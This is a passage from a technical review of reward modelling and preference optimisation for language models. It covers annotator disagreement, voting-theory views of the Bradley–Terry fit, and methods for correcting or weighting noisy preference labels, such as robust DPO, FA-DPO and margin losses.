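When comparisons are spread evenly, the fitted model ranks responses by their total wins, which voting theorists call a Borda count, as in Procaccia and colleagues' examples with copied responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds for any "hidden context" if data are unlimited and each response's reward can be fitted freely. Hidden context is their term for whatever affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions applied. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*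 (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO.

The ranking depends on the even spread of comparisons. If annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first. Developers don't control these frequencies in ordinary preference datasets, so the order of two contested responses can depend on which comparisons they happened to collect.

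A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the majority in the example pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would come first.

Still, B is a reasonable choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent of people rank A last. A rule that always follows the majority would ignore this difference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the comparisons behind DPO as a tournament between responses and suggests using other voting rules, including ones that pick A here because it beats every rival. Choosing between these rules is a decision about fairness, which developers make, perhaps without noticing, when they use the standard loss.

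### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of rewards, to cover the values that different people or instructions would assign to it. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and A beats B with probability

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of reward levels. In both, training maximises the probability of the observed choices.

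They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. In the first version of the method, differences between responses' mean rewards accounted for 0.89 of the variance in rewards when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share on the combined labels shows that the method detected the conflict between the two instructions.

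The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. With the version that used fixed reward levels, the rate was 32.1 per cent when it ranked answers by their mean reward, but 13.4 per cent when it ranked them by the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, two points below the standard model's.

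These distributions are still inferred from single binary labels, so their widths depend on the assumed shape. If two responses have the same mean, the formula gives an even split whatever the widths. An even split on one pair therefore can't show on its own whether people feel strongly or don't care.

### What annotators disagree about

Datasets with several labels per pair provide more direct evidence. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual annotations from MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair contested if annotators favoured different responses, excluding pairs on which every preference was slight. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. They then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned each one or more causes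 of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about refusals, mainly in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. But the samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. For example, annotators may disagree about two responses of different length because some like brevity, or because one skimmed the longer response and missed its best point. Repeat labels from the same annotators would have tested the conclusion more directly.

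The same study trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
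| Most annotators declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on majority labels removes the evidence of disagreement, so high confidence on contested pairs is unsurprising. Training on all labels lowered confidence on every type of pair but still didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. Contested pairs got a probability of 66 per cent, which isn't extreme for a three-to-one split, but pairs without opposition got almost the same figure. The Bradley–Terry formula allows smaller score gaps on contested pairs, so the networks evidently did not learn which differences between responses people disagree about.

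Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small reward gap could identify contested pairs. They scored each model by its chance of ranking a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on all labels scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. A reward-distribution model, trained to match the spread of annotators' answers, scored 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted preferences about as accurately. The best result on HelpSteer2, 0.65, came from predicting the distribution of the 1-to-5 scores that annotators gave each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method, which uses only wins and losses, scored 0.55 and 0.57. Training on the spread of annotators' answers therefore helps, but none of these models identifies contested pairs reliably. Language models used as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, one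 named a winner for 74 per cent of contested pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones.

### Recovering groups from their choices

A developer might hope to discover the groups from the labels and train a model for each. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies when this is possible under the mixed logit, in which people weight known features of a response differently.

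Their negative result has a short proof. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w. If the first half chooses A over B with probability σ(d), the second half does so with probability 1 − σ(d), and the average is exactly one half. This holds for every pair, so the population looks the same as one in which nobody cares. Unequal groups cancel partly. If 60 per cent have weights w and 40 per cent have −w, the share choosing A is

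0.6 σ(d) + 0.4 (1 − σ(d)) = 0.2 σ(d) + 0.8 × 0.5,

which is what a population with 20 per cent at w and 80 per cent indifferent would produce. The ambiguity in the 60–40 example thus survives even when developers can compare every possible pair of responses.

Asking each person to choose among three responses can distinguish disagreement from indifference. For example, short, medium and long answers might have length scores of −1, 0 and 1, with half of people giving length a weight of 2 and the other half −2. Under the multinomial logit, the short and long answers each win 44 per cent of choices and the medium one wins 12 per cent. If nobody cared about length, each would win a third. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues that one choice per person from three or more options identifies the full distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The theorem requires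 enough variation in the features, tastes independent of which responses people see, and a condition that rules out distributions with very heavy tails. It also assumes that each person's choices follow the multinomial logit.

Even without three-way choices, many pairwise comparisons from the same person identify that person's weights if the comparisons differ in enough ways. There must be at least as many comparisons as features, and the proof of this result takes the person's exact choice probability on each pair as known, which a single answer doesn't provide. The impossibility proof covers one comparison per person, so it may not apply to a dataset that links each annotator's labels. Raheja and Pochhi therefore overstate the impossibility result, which they credit to other authors, when they write in their survey that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

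The experiments show a large gap between these theorems and practice. Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and training a DPO model for each group. One simulation had three personalities, two of them exactly opposed, and each simulated person made a single choice. For the opposed personalities, accuracy was 51.5 and 55.0 per cent when people chose between two options, and 58.4 per cent for both when they chose among three. Training with the true group labels gave 76.0 and 77.3 per cent. For the third personality, two options gave slightly better accuracy than three. In a second simulation, based on opinion surveys from four countries, each person answered 32 pairwise questions. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised accuracy for two countries and lowered it for the other two.

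### Cycles and general preference models

Even when developers know the groups, a single reward may not be able to represent the groups' combined choices. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No reward can match them, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. As in the earlier example of a cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward.

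A general preference model avoids this by not assigning each response a reward. It takes the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that the first beats the second, so it can represent the cycle as three win rates. The developer needs another training target, because no response in the cycle is best. Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi trace to Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle, that policy produces each response a third of the time. In the earlier 60–40 population, it always produces A, which 40 per cent of people rank last.

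We can't tell from ordinary datasets how common such cycles are, because most responses appear in only one comparison. A general preference model also doesn't explain why annotators disagree about a pair. If 60 per cent of them prefer one response, it outputs 60 per cent whether they form two groups with firm, opposing preferences or all share the same slight preference.

### Indifference and conflict in one person

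A single person can also be torn between options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model someone with several priorities, each of which may support a different option. They add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as in their example of choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as when choosing whether the trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers.

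A reward gap is only the difference between the total evidence for each response. Suppose the evidence for A and B is 0.45 and 0.40 on one pair, and 0.05 and 0 on another. The difference is 0.05 both times, so a Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choice probabilities, even though a person judging the first pair faces a hard trade-off and a person judging the second hardly cares. Flanigan and Si show that models of this type are the special case of theirs in which conflict and indifference affect behaviour only through noisy choices.

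The difference between indifference and conflict matters to a developer because either response will satisfy someone who is indifferent, whereas someone in conflict gives up something important with each. Repeated labels or a single option to decline would not separate the two, because people in both states may change their answers or decline. Annotators would need different buttons for "no real difference" and "can't decide".

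Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when undecided, chose by a fixed habit or at random. These choices caused large errors on some measures of learning and modest errors on others. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. The paper concentrates on simpler decisions than writing chatbot answers, so the size of these effects in RLHF is unknown.

Some priorities don't show up in comparisons of single outputs, however carefully people answer. For example, whether a system treats groups of people equally depends on its decisions across many cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons made one case at a time can't reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind.

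### The case for a single average

Developers often have to release one model without knowing who will use it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the average reward across types of user is then the best target. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects how much people care. Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found seem easy to settle later, since a user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one. Disagreements about refusals are harder, because the developer has to set a policy before anyone asks.

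Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by this average if people's departures from a response's average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. This assumption is plausible when the departures come from careless scoring or small differences in taste. It fails when some responses are more divisive than others, as A is in the 60–40 example.

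In such cases the labels may not be enough to determine the average reward. Suppose a 60% majority's rewards for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 10 and 5. The average is 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the majority valued B at 1 instead of 9, B's average would fall to 4.6 and A would be the better choice. Both groups would still rank the responses as before, so people who always chose their favourite would give the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average rewards from such comparisons. Their example is an assistant for college applicants, most of them from high-income families who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A label from one of the few users who badly need that information counts the same as a label from someone mildly bored by it.

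*The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Some underweighting of strong preferences may be welcome, since a small group with extreme views could otherwise dominate the average. The average reward is a defensible target for a single model, but a reward fitted to anonymous binary labels does not estimate it reliably. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about the annotators can improve results substantially.

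## Can unreliable labels be found, corrected or discounted?

Developers with a finished preference dataset usually can't ask the annotators what they meant. They can look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data and remove them, reverse them or give them less weight, while keeping the Bradley–Terry model. These repairs work well in experiments where researchers flipped the labels themselves. Real data are harder to repair, because a trained model's predictions will conflict with some labels that are slips and others that reflect minority tastes or the ordinary randomness of people's choices.

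### A vote by ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and averaged the difference over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25 per cent of the training pairs, which means that the models, on average, gave the rejected response a higher reward even though they had trained on the annotator's label.

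Pairs with an average gap near zero often look like real ties. In one pair, a user wanted help with a running routine and both replies only asked what the user wanted. The average gap was 0.003. In contrast, when someone asked for a singer's home address, the gap was 9.16 in favor of the refusal over the answer.

As a check, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 label them in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 95.6 per cent of the time in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4 per cent in the group near zero and 16.4 per cent in the group with the lowest gaps. The vote therefore identifies labels that another judge would usually reject too, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases.

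The negative averages don't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong. If every pair had a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, randomness in annotators' choices alone would make a perfect reward model disagree with one label in four. Many of the negative averages are also close to zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reports that 83.6 per cent of the averages lie between −0.6 and 2.94. At most 16.4 per cent are therefore below −0.6, so at least a third of the negative ones lie between −0.6 and zero.

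### Removing, flipping and softening suspect labels

Wang and colleagues divided the training pairs into tenths by average gap and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. They also tried flipping labels and label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with a softer one such as 0.9.

| Pairs, ranked by average gap | Model trained on the recorded labels | Effect of correcting the labels |
|---|---|---|
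| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing | Flipping improved accuracy, and smoothing reduced the harm |
| Next 20% | About as good as guessing | Smoothing had almost no effect |
| Highest 10% | Better than guessing, but overfitted quickly | Smoothing improved accuracy |

The first row follows partly from how the researchers chose the pairs. The lowest group contains labels that contradict what the models learned from the whole dataset, so a model trained only on that group will tend to predict the opposite of what those models predict, and flipping the labels will make it agree with them. The same would happen if these labels recorded a minority's sincere preferences.

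Removing the suspect pairs also helped. When the researchers started with the clearest pairs and added weaker ones, accuracy on held-out pairs did not decline with longer training as long as they left out the contradicted labels. When they started with the contradicted labels, they needed a lot of good data to overcome them.

The results on the full dataset are harder to interpret. Reward models trained on uncorrected labels predicted held-out human labels better than models trained on flipped or smoothed ones. The latter were steadier when the researchers tested them against GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, or only on pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained on uncorrected labels had overfitted to noise.

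However, random flips can't explain that advantage. If a share f of the held-out labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a scores f + (1 − 2f)a on them, so better models still score higher than worse ones. The uncorrected models must have learned something repeatable about the annotators. It could be a bad habit, such as trusting confident answers, or a preference that GPT-4's judgments don't reflect.

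The researchers also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. With uncorrected labels, the language model's distance from the reference rose rapidly and erratically late in training, while with corrected labels it rose steadily. GPT-4 judged the resulting models and found a significant improvement on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and a smaller one on 100 ordinary prompts. A model trained with a margin term and no corrected labels also improved on the harmful prompts, so the corrections may not account for the whole gain.

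### Two losses for a known flip rate

Another approach keeps every label and changes the loss to allow for flips. Suppose annotators flip a known share f of their labels. Let d be the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's, and write the standard loss as ℓ(d) = −log σ(d).

Label smoothing mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse:

(1 − f) ℓ(d) + f ℓ(−d).

The label-smoothed loss has slope σ(d) − (1 − f), where d is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses and f is the assumed share of flipped labels. The loss for a single label is therefore lowest when d is ln((1 − f)/f), or about 2.2 when f is 10 per cent. Training on the standard loss would keep widening the gap. The DPO version is called conservative DPO, after a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell.

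Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse loss instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

[(1 − f) ℓ(d) − f ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2f).

On average, this equals the loss that the unflipped label would have produced. To see why, let d now be the gap in favour of the response that the annotator really preferred. The record is right with probability 1 − f and contributes the expression above. It is wrong with probability f and contributes the same expression with d and −d exchanged. In the average, ℓ(−d) has the coefficient

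[−(1 − f)f + f(1 − f)] / (1 − 2f) = 0,

and ℓ(d) has the coefficient

[(1 − f)² − f²] / (1 − 2f) = 1.

Only ℓ(d), the clean loss, remains. The same correction works for a separate reward model.

Because ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, the smoothed loss equals ℓ(d) + fd, which penalises wide gaps, and the robust DPO loss equals ℓ(d) − fd/(1 − 2f), which rewards them. If A wins a share s of many recorded labels, smoothing fits a win probability of f + (1 − 2f)s, while robust DPO fits (s − f)/(1 − 2f). Random flips have already moved s towards one half. Smoothing moves the fitted probability even closer to one half, while robust DPO corrects for the flips.

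Robust DPO is riskier when a network memorises individual labels. A single label gives s = 1, and the formula then gives a win probability above one, so no finite gap minimises the loss. The standard loss has no finite minimum point either, but its push to widen the gap fades as the gap grows, while the push from robust DPO never falls below f/(1 − 2f), or 0.125 at a flip rate of 10 per cent. Smoothing therefore protects against memorised errors but shrinks gaps further, whereas robust DPO reduces the shrinkage but makes memorised errors worse.

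### When the flip rate is wrong

The next table gives the gap each loss fits when the true flip rate is 10 per cent and labels are unlimited. The smoothing column uses the correct rate.

| True gap | Standard loss | Smoothing | Robust, assuming 5% | Robust, assuming 10% | Robust, assuming 15% | Robust, assuming 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.67 | No limit |
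| 3 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 2.22 | 3.00 | No limit | No limit |

Guessing the flip rate too low is safer than guessing it too high, because an underestimate still corrects part of the shrinkage in the gaps between scores, while an overestimate exaggerates those gaps and can make them grow without limit.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. On HH-RLHF they tried rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and 10 per cent gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But no loss in the table changes which response has the higher reward, so the rate with the best accuracy may just suit the training run, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how often annotators make mistakes.

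Even when a correction uses the right flip rate, f, noisy labels carry less information than clean ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)². It is about 1.6 times the bound for clean labels at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2.8 times at 20 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. The result assumes that the reference model's responses cover the relevant features well.

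### Tests of robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs that clearly differed in sentiment, flipped each label with 40 per cent probability, and trained on 10,000 of these pairs. The table gives the average true reward of the trained model's reviews.

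| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered all of the lost reward with DPO and most of it with reinforcement learning. Smoothing helped only with reinforcement learning. But these were the best conditions for the method, since every pair was clear and every label had the same chance of being flipped.

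Using HH-RLHF with its original labels, the researchers measured how much training raised each model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the improvement was 45.8 per cent with standard DPO, 39.2 per cent with smoothing and 51.2 per cent with robust DPO. The three methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2 Large, with smaller differences. Language models judged the comparisons, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

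### A separate flip probability for each pair

People probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both responses are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a flip probability for each pair. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner, the loss is

−log[(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)].

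The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for the chance that it was flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss with a single f and objected that its average differs from the clean loss, but it still leads to the same reward gap as robust DPO when labels are plentiful and f is correct.

The two losses treat individual labels very differently. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, they give these weights to a label in pushing the gap towards its recorded winner:

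| Model's probability for the recorded winner | Standard DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, and relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel the effect of any that are wrong. FA-DPO gives little weight to such labels. A label has no weight if its estimated flip probability is one half, and above one half FA-DPO trains towards the response that the annotator rejected.

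A logistic regression estimates the flip probability from the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the average of the two responses' values and the absolute difference between them, so the order of the responses doesn't matter. After a warm-up period for the flip estimator, training alternates between the estimator and the language model.

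The paper proves that FA-DPO finds the same solution as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip estimator converges quickly if the language model's preference probabilities are correct. In practice, the method has to learn both. The labels alone can't determine both, because a 90 per cent preference for A with 20 per cent of labels flipped gives A 74 per cent of the labels, and so does a 10 per cent preference with 80 per cent flipped. The method therefore depends on the language model being mostly right early on. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was between 77 and 85 per cent without the warm-up and between 97 and 99 per cent with it.

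Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. These results are for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Accuracy is how often the model's implicit rewards match unflipped test labels, and the win rate is how often another language model judges its responses better than the starting model's.

| Labels flipped | Measure | Standard DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
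|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Accuracy | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| None added | Win rate | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| 20% | Accuracy | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 20% | Win rate | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| 40% | Accuracy | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| 40% | Win rate | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO kept its accuracy as flips increased, while the other methods' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, its accuracy was 65.0 per cent under standard DPO and 78.9 per cent under FA-DPO. The win rates are less convincing, because standard DPO did better with 40 per cent of labels flipped than with 20 per cent.

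The simulation also suited FA-DPO. It used a logistic model of each pair's features to choose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO uses the same kind of model to find flipped labels. The researchers flipped every label whose score passed a threshold, so the errors followed a fixed rule. Without added flips, a setting closer to ordinary use, FA-DPO was about five percentage points more accurate than standard DPO but had almost the same win rate.

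### Letting the labels drift towards the predictions

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, need neither a flip rate nor a list of suspects. After each pass through the data, they move every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × predicted probability.

They illustrate the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two a thousand times, but the first and third only once. The third response has a 27 per cent chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the standard loss would push its reward infinitely far above the others, and policy training would choose it.

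Iterative data smoothing avoids this because the model learns the two pairs at different speeds. The thousand comparisons move the reward gap to match the observed win rate before their labels have changed much. The single comparison barely moves its gap, so the model keeps predicting about 50 per cent and the label drifts to one half. Training has to stop in time, though. Zhu and colleagues prove that in their simplified model of training, the labels and gaps stop changing only when every label is one half and every gap is zero.

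The same paper gives a reason why a single pass works well with the standard loss. If all rewards start equal, one gradient step over the dataset changes each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses, so the reward of a response compared only once can't change much.

In one test, a 6-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of HH-RLHF responses by the Bradley–Terry rule, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. With the standard loss, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and the true reward of a language model trained against them began to fall after a few thousand steps. With iterative data smoothing, their test loss kept falling and the language model's true reward kept rising.

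These tests show that the method limits overfitting to Bradley–Terry randomness, but they include no careless annotators and no minority with different tastes. The labels can also change quickly because the researchers set b to 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability below 29 per cent after the first pass, the winner's label falls below one half, and later training favours the other response.

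### When the flawed labels judge themselves

Methods that look for suspect labels judge each label by what a model has learned from the others. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer detailed answers and 20 per cent sincerely prefer brief ones. A reward model learns a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of detail, and every label from the minority disagrees with its ranking. If the developer flips those labels, the data become unanimous and the gap has no upper limit. Training ten models doesn't help, because all ten learn from the same majority.

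Flipping labels can distort the rewards even when all annotators have the same taste. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true reward gap between two responses is 1, 27 per cent of the labels favour the weaker one. Reversing those labels makes a modest preference look certain.

Flipping labels may still improve a language model. *RLTHF* (2025), which directs human labelling to the hardest pairs, reversed the labels that its model contradicted. These were 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. DPO improved the starting model more with the reversed labels than with the originals. The paper takes this as a sign that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. But reversing sincere minority labels also makes the data more consistent, which could raise the win rate by itself. The paper acknowledges that wrong labels get mixed up with pairs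 that are hard to judge.

Removing unreliable annotators has a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so removing these people changed whose views decided what counted as harmful, as well as reducing random error.

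### Asking people again

Fresh human labels can test whether the labels a method flags as suspect are wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) finds suspect labels in HH-RLHF by estimating how strongly each training label affects a reward model's behaviour. In a test for sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, four people re-labelled the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. They judged 55 of the suspect labels wrong, compared with 33 of the random ones.

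That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the method is useful for deciding which pairs to check first, but it is a weak basis for automatic correction. Reversing all 100 suspect labels would fix 55 but could spoil up to 45 that were right or tied. The new labels are also an imperfect standard, because two of the four annotators also wrote the paper and, according to the paper, people interpret helpfulness differently.

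*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a way to use human checks on a much larger scale. Its developers test the current reward model on human-verified pairs to find the ones it gets wrong. They then search a large unlabelled pool for similar pairs, have language models label those, and train the next reward model. The first stage produced about a million pairs. Comparing the model with human-verified labels can reveal a mistake even when it is common in the machine labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also lists clearer guidelines and retraining for annotators among the possible remedies, which could prevent the same errors from returning.

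None of the main tests of corrected training used new human judgements of the results. Language models judged the responses from Wang and colleagues' corrected models and from models trained with robust DPO and FA-DPO, and a reward model scored the results of iterative data smoothing. Wang and colleagues defend their use of GPT-4 by reporting that it agreed with human judges 91 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time. But those figures come from a general check of GPT-4's judgements and don't show that it is reliable on the disputed labels, where it agreed with the reward models rather than the annotators.

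A more direct test would be to have annotators repeat a random sample of the comparisons where their labels were contradicted, without seeing their original answers. If most annotators changed their answers, it would be reasonable to flip or discount such labels, but if most gave the same answer again, the correction would be removing real preferences.

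## Should the loss demand a larger reward gap for stronger preferences?

Many annotation tools record which response the annotator prefers and how much better it is. Developers can use these grades to separate strong preferences from slight ones without guessing which labels to trust. The best-known method subtracts a margin from the reward gap in the loss. This stretches the fitted rewards by an amount that depends on how the developer converts grades such as "much better" into numbers. Margins set by human grades have so far produced only small gains.

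### Subtracting a margin

Let d be the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. With a margin m, the loss for the pair becomes

−log σ(d − m),

where m is larger for stronger preferences. The label's weight in widening the gap changes from 1 − σ(d) to 1 − σ(d − m). For a pair that the model already ranks correctly, with a gap of 1, the margin has these effects:

| Margin | Loss | Weight of the label |
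|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

With a margin of 3, the weight doesn't fall to 0.27 until the gap reaches 4. When the gap d equals the margin m, the label still has a weight of 0.5, and the loss keeps falling as d grows past m. A network that memorises single labels will therefore widen the gap without limit, as it does under the standard loss.

In the random-utility account, σ(d − m) is the probability that the annotator's noisy impression of the winner exceeds that of the loser by more than m. But an annotator who chooses "slightly better" also indicates that the difference was not large, and the margin loss does not account for this upper limit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* therefore warns against reading σ(d − m) as the probability of the annotator's grade. The probabilities of the two responses winning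 add up to less than one, so the remaining probability can represent a tie.

Because of this, margin training no longer recovers the Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and every label on a pair gets the same margin, whichever response wins. With unlimited labels, the loss then fits these gaps:

| True reward gap | Fitted gap, margin 1 | Fitted gap, margin 3 |
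|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 5.95 |

The responses keep the same order, but the wider reward gaps affect policy training. At β = 0.1, fitting a gap of 1.65 instead of 1 multiplies the language model's odds of writing the better response by a further factor of about 650.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's Llama 2 chat models made the margin term prominent. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had annotators grade each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They tried two sets of margins for these grades, a larger one of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a smaller one of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

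The grades did predict how hard a pair was. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched about 81 per cent of "significantly better" labels, 68 per cent of "better", 61 per cent of "slightly better" and 55 per cent of "negligibly better". Adding the margin raised average accuracy by only about half a percentage point. It also raised a concern for reinforcement learning by splitting the rewards into two clusters, most clearly under the larger margin schedule.

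Meta dropped the term a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that its benefit diminished as the amount of preference data grew. This is plausible because a reward model trained on more comparisons can learn from win rates which differences matter most, so the grades add less. Meta still distinguished close pairs from clear ones by filtering out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model.

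### Weighting the loss instead

Strength can also multiply the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduces this as scaled Bradley–Terry:

−m log σ(d).

Weighting the loss by whole-number strengths is equivalent to repeating comparisons, such as entering a "much better" comparison three times and a "slightly better" one once. If all the labels on a pair have the same strength, the weights cancel and the fitted gap is the ordinary Bradley–Terry gap. Weighting therefore changes which pairs most influence a shared network without widening every gap.

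The two losses also treat mistakes differently. If the model scores the recorded winner 3 below the loser and the label says "much better", the label's weight is almost 1, the maximum, under the margin loss and 2.9 under the scaled loss. HelpSteer2-Preference, which introduced the scaled loss, presents this heavier penalty as an advantage because the model has made a drastic mistake. It also argues that the scaled loss should cope better with annotation errors, because annotators err more often on slight preferences, which get less weight. But when an annotator marks the wrong response "much better", scaling triples the weight of that error.

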